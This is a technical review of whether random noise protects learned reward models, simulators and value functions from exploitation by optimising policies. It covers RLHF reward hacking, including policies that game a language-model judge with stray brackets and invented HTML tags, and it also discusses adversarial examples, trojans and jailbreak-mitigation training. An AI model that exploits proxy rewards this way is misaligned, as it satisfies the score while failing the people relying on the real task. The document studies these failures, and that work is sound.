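The usual protection against exploitation is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues first studied a variant called reference resets, in which the penalty is re-centred on the current policy, typically every 200 steps. Their task was summarising Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the gold score and the labels for training the proxy.

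In a policy with a billion parameters, the gradient grew sharply after each reset while the proxy score climbed, then shrank once the score levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the proxy's loss on the policy's current answers also fell. Ackermann and colleagues present this as evidence that the reward is more accurate when the gradient is small. But their evidence is a plot of one training run, with no correlation coefficient, and the gradient and the loss could both depend on the stage of training.

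Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary in three of four policies, from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, 68.5 to 76.4 and 54.1 to 70.2. In the fourth, the share was 82.5 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty and 82.0 with resets. Neither a weaker penalty nor a gradually declining one matched the resets, although in theory k rounds with resets have the same ideal solution as a single KL penalty k times weaker. The gains therefore seem to depend on the path that training takes, and not only on how far the policy moves.

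The later experiments used the gradient penalty directly and removed the KL penalty. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. For general instructions, it shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, and for school mathematics, it shows the percentage of test problems the policy solved.

| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
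|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| General instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| General instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| School mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| School mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
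| School mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

On general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences that trained the reward model, so the test would miss any bias GPT-4.1 Nano has. The gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was weak. In a repeat of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment from the beginning, the runs with the most accurate reward model reached 38.5 per cent with a KL penalty, 40.2 with the gradient penalty and 42.4 with resets.

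The judge experiment is the clearest case of exploitation. The judge, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the problem and the correct solution and scored each answer for correctness. Without a penalty, its scores rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed, because the policies had learned to raise their scores with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as this began. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty by 17 points in the smaller policy and 12 in the larger. But accuracy was still 15 and 8 points lower than the same method reached with fixed rules instead of the judge.

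Format rewards complicate the explanation. In the experiments with fixed rules, a correct answer earned 2 points and formatting earned up to 3. Without a penalty, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. With the gradient penalty, its formatting was slightly worse but it gave more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues count the fixation on format as a kind of reward hacking, but the formatting points were not errors in the rules, and nothing suggests that they formed a narrow peak. The gradient penalty may therefore improve training in ways unrelated to sharp errors, which could also explain some of its advantage with the judge. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty on the mathematics tasks, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

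The gradient penalty appears to work less well on summarisation. In a side experiment with the billion-parameter policy, its best result was 58.4 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for the ordinary KL penalty in the main comparison. Those runs had one random seed each and may have differed in other settings. In a separate summarisation test, a strong gradient penalty lowered the proxy's loss on the policy's answers below its starting value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. This is the most direct support for the claim about accuracy, although the loss could also have fallen because the policy's answers had become easier to rank.

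### Deterministic penalties and random noise

Ackermann and colleagues used random weight noise only to estimate sharpness, not to train any policy. They moved the trained weights in 32 random directions and recorded the largest fall in the proxy score. Their training method computes the gradient on a batch of answers, moves the weights a small distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference to estimate the penalty's effect. This calculation is deterministic for a given batch.

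Their results therefore support the idea that avoiding sharp regions can limit exploitation, which is a version of premise 4, but they do not show that random noise avoids those regions well enough. The penalty also acts on the policy's training and leaves the reward model unchanged, so another policy could still find any false peaks. The argument for dropout in the reward model is that it would remove those peaks.

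Evidence from image generators has the same limits. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained an image generator to raise its score from one reward model and used two other reward models as stand-ins for human preference. They defined sharpness as the largest drop in reward that a small change to an image could cause. Over the course of training, sharpness correlated negatively with the scores from the two stand-ins (−0.80 and −0.67). These measurements come from one training process, so the rise in sharpness and the fall in scores could share a cause.

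Kim and Sim then trained generators on the lowest reward within a small neighbourhood, changing either the images or the generator's weights in the direction that lowered the reward most. They report that each version reduced reward hacking and that the two worked best together. In the example of answers on a line, taking the lowest score within 0.5 of each answer would cut the false peak's score to zero, whereas random noise left it at 1. The false hill would still score 3 at its centre.

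Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient penalty may favour peaks that are "flat but incorrect". The penalty could then cause reward hacking, while a small gradient would falsely suggest that nothing was wrong. They did not observe this and knew of no proxy reward with such peaks. A reward model's preference for long answers is a plausible candidate, but their reward-model experiments capped answers at 106 tokens, which left the policies little room to exploit it.

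## Why resistance to random noise is not resistance to an optimiser

A network has good average-case robustness if random changes to its inputs or activations usually have little effect on its output. It has good worst-case robustness if no change up to a given size has a large effect. For a network f, an input x and a change δ, the two measures are:

- average case: the typical size of f(x + δ) − f(x) when δ is random
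- worst case: the largest value of f(x + δ) − f(x) for any δ up to the given size

Training with dropout or injected noise lowers the average loss over random disturbances. Training a policy against a learned objective favours whatever changes raise the score, so the relevant measure is closer to the worst-case loss. The average and worst-case losses can differ greatly when there are many inputs.

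### Ten thousand small weights

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The Euclidean norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input receives independent noise of size 0.01. Each disturbance changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The signs are random, so most of these changes cancel, and the output typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. An optimiser can instead move each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. All 10,000 changes then add up, and the output rises by 1, which is 100 times as much.

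Random noise of size s on each input typically moves a linear model's output by about s√(Σ wᵢ²), while a change of the same size chosen by an optimiser moves it by s Σ |wᵢ|. Dropout and weight decay penalise sums of squares, so they control the first quantity much better than the second. With 10,000 weights and √(Σ wᵢ²) = 1, Σ |wᵢ| can range from 1, if only one weight is nonzero, to 100.

Suppose that this model is a proxy and that the gold score does not depend on half of the inputs, so the proxy's 5,000 weights on those inputs are errors. An optimiser can raise the proxy score by 0.5 without changing the gold score by moving each of those inputs by 0.01. If every input has a mean square of 1, the erroneous weights add only 0.5 to the dropout penalty at p = 0.5. The cancelling weights (10, −9) in the earlier two-input example had a penalty of 181, but moving each input by 0.01 would raise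 their output by only 0.19.

Dropout also fails to single out the false weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated, dropout at this rate is ridge regression with λ = 1, which halves every least-squares weight, true or false. The proxy still ranks all answers in the same order, so the policy has the same reasons to change them. (If training includes a KL penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling that penalty.)

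Premise 4 is therefore only partly right. Some exploitable errors come from large weights that cancel each other out, and dropout shrinks those weights. Others consist of many small effects that an optimiser can push in the same direction, and no single unit contributes much to them.

### Adversarial examples and dropout

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong output. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and predates 2025, but the arithmetic above does not depend on the type of network.

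Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If n weights have average size m, changing every input by ε can raise the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets larger. They argued that ReLU networks and similar models behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. To test this, they computed the gradient of the loss for each image and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss. The table shows results for handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25.

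| Training method | Error on adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 89.4% |
| Random noise of +0.25 or −0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Random noise between −0.25 and 0.25 on each pixel | 90.4% |
| Average of twelve networks | 91.1% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Adversarial training uses both ordinary and adversarial examples, and recomputes the adversarial ones as the network changes. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel made almost no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such noise is on average unrelated to any pattern of weights, so most noisy images are hardly more difficult than the originals and some are easier.

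They also state that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples, but they did not compare networks trained with and without it. Their experiment with twelve networks is still informative because each was trained with its own dropout masks. Dropout clearly did not prevent the errors, although it might have reduced them slightly.

The same experiment casts doubt on averaging as a protection. After dropout training, the full network approximates an average over many thinned networks. But the average of twelve separately trained networks still misclassified 87.9 per cent of adversarial examples designed for just one of them. Averaging might remove errors peculiar to one network, but it cannot remove the many errors that networks trained on the same data share.

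Penalising the sum of absolute weights, which determines the worst case in a linear model, did not solve the problem either. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied this penalty to the first layer of a deep network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 kept the training error above 5 per cent. Weaker penalties let the network learn but did not improve its accuracy on new images.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles a policy producing unusual answers. They gave a digit classifier images of random noise, and it assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35 per cent of them. Training could reduce this error rate to zero, but the trained network still made such errors when they moved a noise image one step along the gradient. By analogy, a reward model that has learned to give random nonsense a low score might still give a high score to nonsense that a policy has optimised.

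### What errors under random noise reveal

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that if the boundary between two classes curves little enough, a random change must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the classification, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the ratio is about 100. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had found a ratio of at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

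This fixed ratio also means that the two kinds of robustness are linked. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ on each input and a linear model makes errors at a rate of μ, that distance is

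−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For an error rate of 1 per cent it is 2.33σ. With σ = 0.1 and small photographs made up of 3,072 numbers, the noise typically has a length of 5.54, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

Several neural networks came close to this prediction. Training on noisy images reduced errors under noise and increased the distance to the nearest error, so it gives some worst-case protection. Adversarial training increased this distance more than noise training did, but was less effective at reducing errors under noise.

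The formula also shows that a test with random noise can establish little. With σ = 0.1, the error rate would have to be below one in 10²³ for the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, and that is far too low to measure by sampling. A network could make no errors on a million noisy copies of an image and still make one on an input close to the original.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can provide a worst-case guarantee if it stays on after training. In randomised smoothing, a classifier examines many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an adversary must move the input to change that answer. With two classes, if the most common one has probability P under noise of standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

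R = σΦ⁻¹(P)

can alter the result. With σ = 0.5 and P = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is about 1.16. It is the largest that P alone can justify.

They trained classifiers on noisy photographs from 1,000 classes and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the smoothed classifier is correct and no adversary can change its prediction by altering the image within the radius. A radius of 1 allows a change to one pixel value from 0 to its maximum of 255, or to 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

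| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without an adversary | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

The guarantee holds, but only for perturbations much smaller than the noise it requires. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the radius certified in the second row is 1. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction needed only about 100 copies.

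Smoothing also doesn't reduce the effect of the 10,000 small weights. Cohen and colleagues show that a smoothed linear classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the original. The noise averages to zero, so the guarantee only covers perturbations smaller than the input's original distance from the boundary.

A reward model returns a score instead of a class, but Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result that also covers scores. If a score always lies between 0 and 1 and is averaged over Gaussian noise, then Φ⁻¹(average score) changes by at most the distance moved divided by σ. An answer with an average score of 0.5 can therefore reach at most 0.84 after moving a distance of σ, 0.98 after 2σ and 0.999 after 3σ. Smoothing limits what a policy can gain from narrow errors close to its starting point. However, the policy can move farther unless training separately limits it, and a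 broad error can survive the averaging.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Randomness can also make a network look robust by interfering with the method used to test it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine adversarial-example defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, misleading or too noisy to follow, although adversarial examples still existed. Their improved attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

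One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets activations to zero while the classifier is in use, with probabilities that depend on their size. Athalye and colleagues describe this as essentially dropout. The original test of the method used a single step along the gradient for one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step. Accuracy on small photographs fell to 9 per cent when they could change each pixel by up to 0.015 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and to zero at a limit of 0.031.

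Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors measured 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed averaging over more random choices as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over these choices reduced accuracy to zero. By contrast, a classifier with adversarial training and no randomness kept 47 per cent accuracy on small photographs with changes of up to 0.031.

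These results concern noise during use, so they don't show what dropout does when applied only in training. They are most relevant to a developer who keeps dropout on while a reward model scores a policy's answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually receives only the reward model's scores, not its gradient, so hiding that gradient gives no protection. Policy training also already averages over many scores, much as the improved attacks averaged over several gradients.

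Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of hidden gradients, such as random search finding adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. Other researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the checklist misses some cases and so cannot prove a defence sound, particularly one that injects noise. Ford and colleagues suggest also measuring errors under random noise, because a defence that moves errors further from the input should also make them rarer under noise.

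### Random and adversarial changes to hidden activations

Dropout usually acts on hidden activations, so the most relevant comparison is between random and chosen changes there. This also suits language models, because text cannot be altered by a tiny amount but activations can. Latent adversarial training searches for the small change to a layer's activations that does most harm, then trains the network to give the right output despite it. If f computes the activations, g turns them into an output and y is the desired output, the method solves

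min over weights of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)].

Training with random noise minimises the average loss over perturbations, rather than the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises. If a layer has 4,096 activations per token and the output depends on them roughly linearly, a change chosen to maximise its effect on the output has about √4,096 = 64 times the effect of a typical random change of the same length.

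Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared latent adversarial training with random changes of the same length, and with ordinary adversarial training on the inputs (or on word embeddings, the first numerical representation of a text). They planted trojans, faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and then trained the models on clean data. They measured whether the trojans disappeared and whether the models resisted kinds of attack not used in training. They compared the methods by the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary data.

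With a photograph classifier, all the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness came from latent adversarial training rather than random noise. It improved the trade-off by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, and by 1.5 per cent more for trojans triggered by natural features. With a classifier that detected descriptions of injuries in text, its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was only 1.1 per cent for human-written attacks and 1.0 per cent for trojans. Latent adversarial training did not always beat random noise on this task, although it gave the best results where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced. Casper and colleagues give the comparison with random noise only in charts.

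The gap may have been smaller for text partly because the tests were different. The unfamiliar attacks on the photograph classifier altered each test image to cause an error. The attacks on the text classifier were existing examples written by people, which nobody had optimised against the newly trained models. Random noise may look nearly as good as a worst-case method when the test doesn't use an optimiser.

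The largest model Casper and colleagues tested was Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and they perturbed the fourth of its 32 layers. Latent adversarial training removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, all three methods, including random noise, made a trojan more entrenched. Training with noise can therefore strengthen an existing fault if the training data never include the trigger that would reveal it.

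Most of the more recent work still searches for harmful changes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also perturbs the fourth layer of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses latent adversarial training to make models respond consistently when a user rewords a prompt. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embedding layer and three later layers. It limits each change to a length of 6.0 and takes 16 gradient steps to find it, whereas random noise needs no search. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still presents the method as a way to save computation, because searching for harmful text token by token takes even more.

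*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains with random changes of a fixed size in selected layers instead of searching for the worst direction. After only 20 training steps, it blends the new weights with the original ones to preserve the model's general abilities. The study chose the layers with a test that also used random changes. Some weaknesses in safety training must therefore be large enough to find without a search for the worst direction, and noise training is most likely to help with those.

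### Optimisers that can only sample

The worst case can be too pessimistic about noise training, because a policy often has no access to the reward model's gradient. Best-of-n sampling, for instance, needs only the scores. In the example with 10,000 small weights, if each sample is a random change of size 0.01 per input, the best of 1,000 samples raises the output by about 0.03 and the best of 60,000 by about 0.04, whereas the change chosen using the gradient raises it by 1.

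The reply is weaker when the optimiser learns from its samples. If the scores contain no noise, it could change one input at a time and record whether the score rises. After 10,000 such tests, it would have found the sign of every weight and could obtain the full increase of 1, whereas keeping the best of 10,000 random changes would gain only about 0.04. Reinforcement learning is less systematic, but it also uses past scores to choose what to try next.

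Restricting the search to a few directions also gives only limited protection. Fawzi and colleagues studied an adversary that can search only m random directions out of d. The shortest harmful change it can find is about √(d/m) times longer than with a full search. With 10,000 input dimensions, that is 10 times longer if the adversary can search 1 per cent of the directions, and 100 times longer if it can search only one.

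Samples from a language model also differ from independent noise. Longer or more confident answers change many features together, and if the reward model responds to all of these changes in the same direction, the effects add up. Ordinary sampling can therefore produce combined changes that independent noise almost never would. This could help explain why Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling alone made the gold score peak and then fall.

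*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 FAR.AI essay, argues that the risk of exploitation depends on how much computation the policy has and how much it can learn about the objective. As an example, it describes a policy that researchers trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo, which had been trained to withstand opponents but not this one. The policy used less than 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into training KataGo, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against a version stronger than any human player.

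Athalye and colleagues insist that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten times as long. This rule makes sense in security, where the defender cannot control how long an attacker keeps trying. But a developer training a policy can limit the amount of optimisation by choosing n or stopping early. Noise that merely slows exploitation could therefore still be useful, but only if it slows exploitation more than it slows genuine improvement.

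## Noise in learned simulators and value functions

Practice in the real environment can be slow or expensive for an agent, so a developer can instead train a network to imitate the environment and let the agent practise on that. This network, called a learned simulator or world model, predicts what happens next from the current situation and the agent's action. The agent learns whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator makes a mistake. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation and describes it as the central weakness of training on a learned model. The simulator is most likely to make mistakes in situations its training data did not cover, and the agent's own actions determine which situations come up.

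### Monsters that never fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a clear example, using a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent dodges by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

1. Record 10,000 games played with random actions.
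2. Train a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. Train the simulator to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent dies, from the current numbers, the agent's action and a running memory of the game.
4. Train a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the simulator.
5. Test the controller in the real game, which it has never played.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. Monsters in the real game can't be stopped this way. Ha and Schmidhuber say that a policy like this looks good in the simulator but fails in the real game, although they give no separate scores for this agent.

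They also explain that the trick was easy to find because the controller received the simulator's memory as one of its inputs, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. The controller could therefore learn which movements pushed that memory into states without fireballs.

### Making the simulator more random

The simulator predicts a mixture of bell curves for the next frame, then draws the frame from that mixture. Different curves can represent different events, such as a monster firing or holding still. A temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual rule is to raise each curve's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

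If a monster has a 10 per cent chance of firing at temperature τ = 1, the chance falls to 1.2 per cent at τ = 0.5 and about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1. It rises to 13 per cent at τ = 1.15 and 16 per cent at τ = 1.3. Higher temperatures also make fireballs fly less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and their spread.

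| Temperature (τ) | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the simulator and slightly worse than random actions in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.10, the simulator never switches to the outcome in which a monster fires, "no matter what the agent does". Almost any policy then gets a perfect score, so the agent has no reason to learn to dodge, and the gap between the two scores need not reflect exploitation. Low temperatures removed randomness that the simulator needed, so these rows provide little evidence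 about the benefit of adding extra randomness.

The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is more informative, because τ = 1 keeps the simulator's learned estimate of how random the game is. Raising the temperature to 1.15 lowered the score in the simulator but raised the real score from 868 to 1,092. At 1.30 the real score fell to 753, lower than with no added randomness, because the simulated game was too hard to learn from. But the agent trained at 1.30 was more consistent, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

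The table appears to rest on one trained agent per temperature, so some of the differences could be luck. The gain at 1.15 could also come from practice against erratic fireballs, which could make an agent better at dodging even if the simulator had no errors to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber did not count exploits at each temperature, so this explanation remains possible. A developer also needs the real game to find the best temperature, so the simulator cannot fully replace it.

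Still, there is good reason to expect randomness to discourage this kind of exploit. If a trick must work at all 2,100 steps of a game and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each, it lasts the whole game only 12 per cent of the time. Noise inside the simulator therefore lowers a fragile trick's average score, whereas zero-mean noise added to the final score would leave that average unchanged. This result may not carry over to a reward model that scores a finished answer once, because there is no long chain of steps over which small failures can accumulate.

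### Jakobi's principle

Temperature adds noise to everything the simulator predicts. Two decades earlier, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, had proposed a more selective method. He used simulated evolution to design robot controllers, testing many candidates in a simulation and breeding from the best. His simulations were hand-written and deliberately crude, and he divided their contents in two:

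- **What the controller may rely on.** These features resemble the real world, and the simulation varies them slightly from trial to trial, so that the controller learns to tolerate modelling errors.
- **Everything else.** These features are arbitrary or wrong, and the simulation varies them so much from trial to trial that only a controller that ignores them can do well consistently.

In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation had no junction, so when the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction would have an opening, and a controller might have learned to use that wall. To make the sensor readings from that stretch of wall meaningless, Jakobi set them very high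 in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the width and length of the corridors, and made small changes to the wheel speeds and sensor ranges. The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot.

A second robot had to use a camera to steer towards a white triangle rather than a white square, under lights that flashed at different rates. It succeeded in 195 of 200 real-world trials. Controllers that other researchers had evolved directly on the same robot were about 80 per cent reliable in suitable light and failed completely under the flashing lights. Jakobi also used a different kind of control network, so the simulation may not account for all of the improvement.

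Adding noise everywhere is easier, but a controller can learn to depend on noise that is always there. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey compared simulations with no noise, the noise level they measured on the real robot, and twice that level. They scored out of 10 how closely each controller's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
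|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Moving towards a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure averages five evolutionary runs, and the marks were subjective. But one light-seeking controller evolved under double noise failed on the real robot for a clear reason. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were just too weak to turn the wheels. In the simulation, the extra noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold at once and drove the robot forward. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the wall behind it.

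Jakobi concluded that conditions should change between trials as well as within them. Ha and Schmidhuber kept the temperature constant while each agent trained, so an agent could in principle have come to rely on that temperature, though their results show no evidence that any did.

Jakobi's principle is hard to apply to learned objectives because someone has to know which features are wrong. Jakobi knew that his simulation had no junction because he had left it out, but nobody has a list of the features that a learned simulator or a reward model gets wrong.

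A developer who suspects a particular error, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, could not remove it by adding random length bonuses that average zero, because a policy responds mainly to the average score. Jakobi's method avoids this problem by replacing the misleading readings with ones that have nothing in common from one trial to the next.

### Recent work on exploitable simulators

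*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. By this definition, a simulator that gives every policy the same perfect score would not be exploitable. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator at τ = 0.10 came close to scoring policies this way, which is another reason to treat its failure separately from the fireball trick.

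The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A simulator with added noise is still imperfect, so the result should apply to it too. Noise may change which policies the simulator ranks wrongly, but it is unlikely to make the whole ranking correct. For a weaker definition of exploitation, the paper derives a safe horizon within which an agent can plan without exploiting the simulator.

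*RENEW* works towards repairing exploited simulators with preferences. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a separate threat, small malicious changes to what a finished agent observes, but mentions methods that build constraints or uncertainty estimates into training. None of these remedies involves changing the temperature. It is unclear how widely developers still add randomness to prevent exploitation, because many simulators already sample their predictions, and sampling at τ = 1 does not deliberately increase the randomness.

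### Target smoothing in value functions

A value function has a similar weakness. It predicts the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. This prediction is written Q(s, a). Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action the policy would choose next and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value function thus learns partly from its own predictions, while the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted values.

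This combination produces overestimates even when the errors average zero. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is +1 unless all ten are too low, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which is 0.998 on average. That estimate enters the target for the previous situation, so the error spreads to earlier situations.

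Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proposed a method called TD3 that counters this in three ways. It trains two value functions and uses the lower of their two predictions in the target. It updates the policy only half as often as the value functions. It also adds noise to the action in the target:

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′) + ε).

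The noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5, for actions that range from −1 to 1. Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned that a policy can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate. Averaging over nearby actions shrinks these peaks, as it shrank the false peak in the earlier example of answers on a line.

The noise reduces how much of a false peak at s′ passes into the targets for earlier situations, but it does not directly flatten the peak itself. A broad overestimate passes through almost unchanged. The noise also changes what the value function estimates, because the target is computed as if future actions will be slightly inaccurate. A path along the edge of a cliff then gets a lower value than one a few steps away, even if the value function contains no errors. Fujimoto and colleagues note that policies learned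 from such estimates tend to be safer.

They tested the three parts of TD3 separately on simulated walking and running robots. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the lower of two predictions | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
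| None of the three parts | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Smoothing only | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

Removing the smoothing reduced the reward by 28 per cent on Hopper, 12 per cent on Walker2d, 6 per cent on HalfCheetah and less than 1 per cent on Ant. Removing the use of the lower of two predictions reduced it far more on three of the four tasks, including by 80 per cent on Ant. Adding smoothing alone gave modest gains on three tasks but worsened the result on Hopper. Smoothing therefore seems to be a useful addition to TD3, but not its main protection against overestimates.

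A likely reason is that taking the lower of two predictions can reduce an overestimate of any width, provided that the two value functions do not share it, while smoothing mainly helps with narrow overestimates. However, Fujimoto and colleagues compared value estimates with true returns only for the older method that TD3 builds on and for versions with two value estimates. For smoothing by itself they report only rewards, which do not show whether it helped by reducing narrow overestimates.

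### Noise in the objective and noise in the agent

These experiments support the idea that noise in an objective can reduce exploitation, but mostly not in the way the argument for dropout requires. Dropout is supposed to leave a network with fewer errors after the noise stops. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature changes how a trained simulator samples its predictions without changing its weights, so any protection disappears when a developer lowers the temperature again.

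They also injected noise while training the simulator. According to the supplement to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the shorter version of their paper, they drew a slightly different compressed version of each frame every time they used it, to prevent overfitting. If they trained the exploited simulator the same way, this noise did not prevent the fireball trick. It may still have removed other errors, but they did not train a simulator without it for comparison.

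TD3 is closer to the dropout argument, because its noise affects what the value function learns. But the noise enters through the training targets, not through a mask that separates cancelling weights inside the network. The value function also keeps learning alongside the policy, so if the policy tries an overrated action and gets a low reward, training can correct the estimate. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains gets no such correction.

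The experiments provide less evidence about noise in the agent. Fujimoto and colleagues added random noise to the agent's actions while it gathered experience, whether or not they used smoothing. Smoothing therefore improved results even when this exploration noise was already present.

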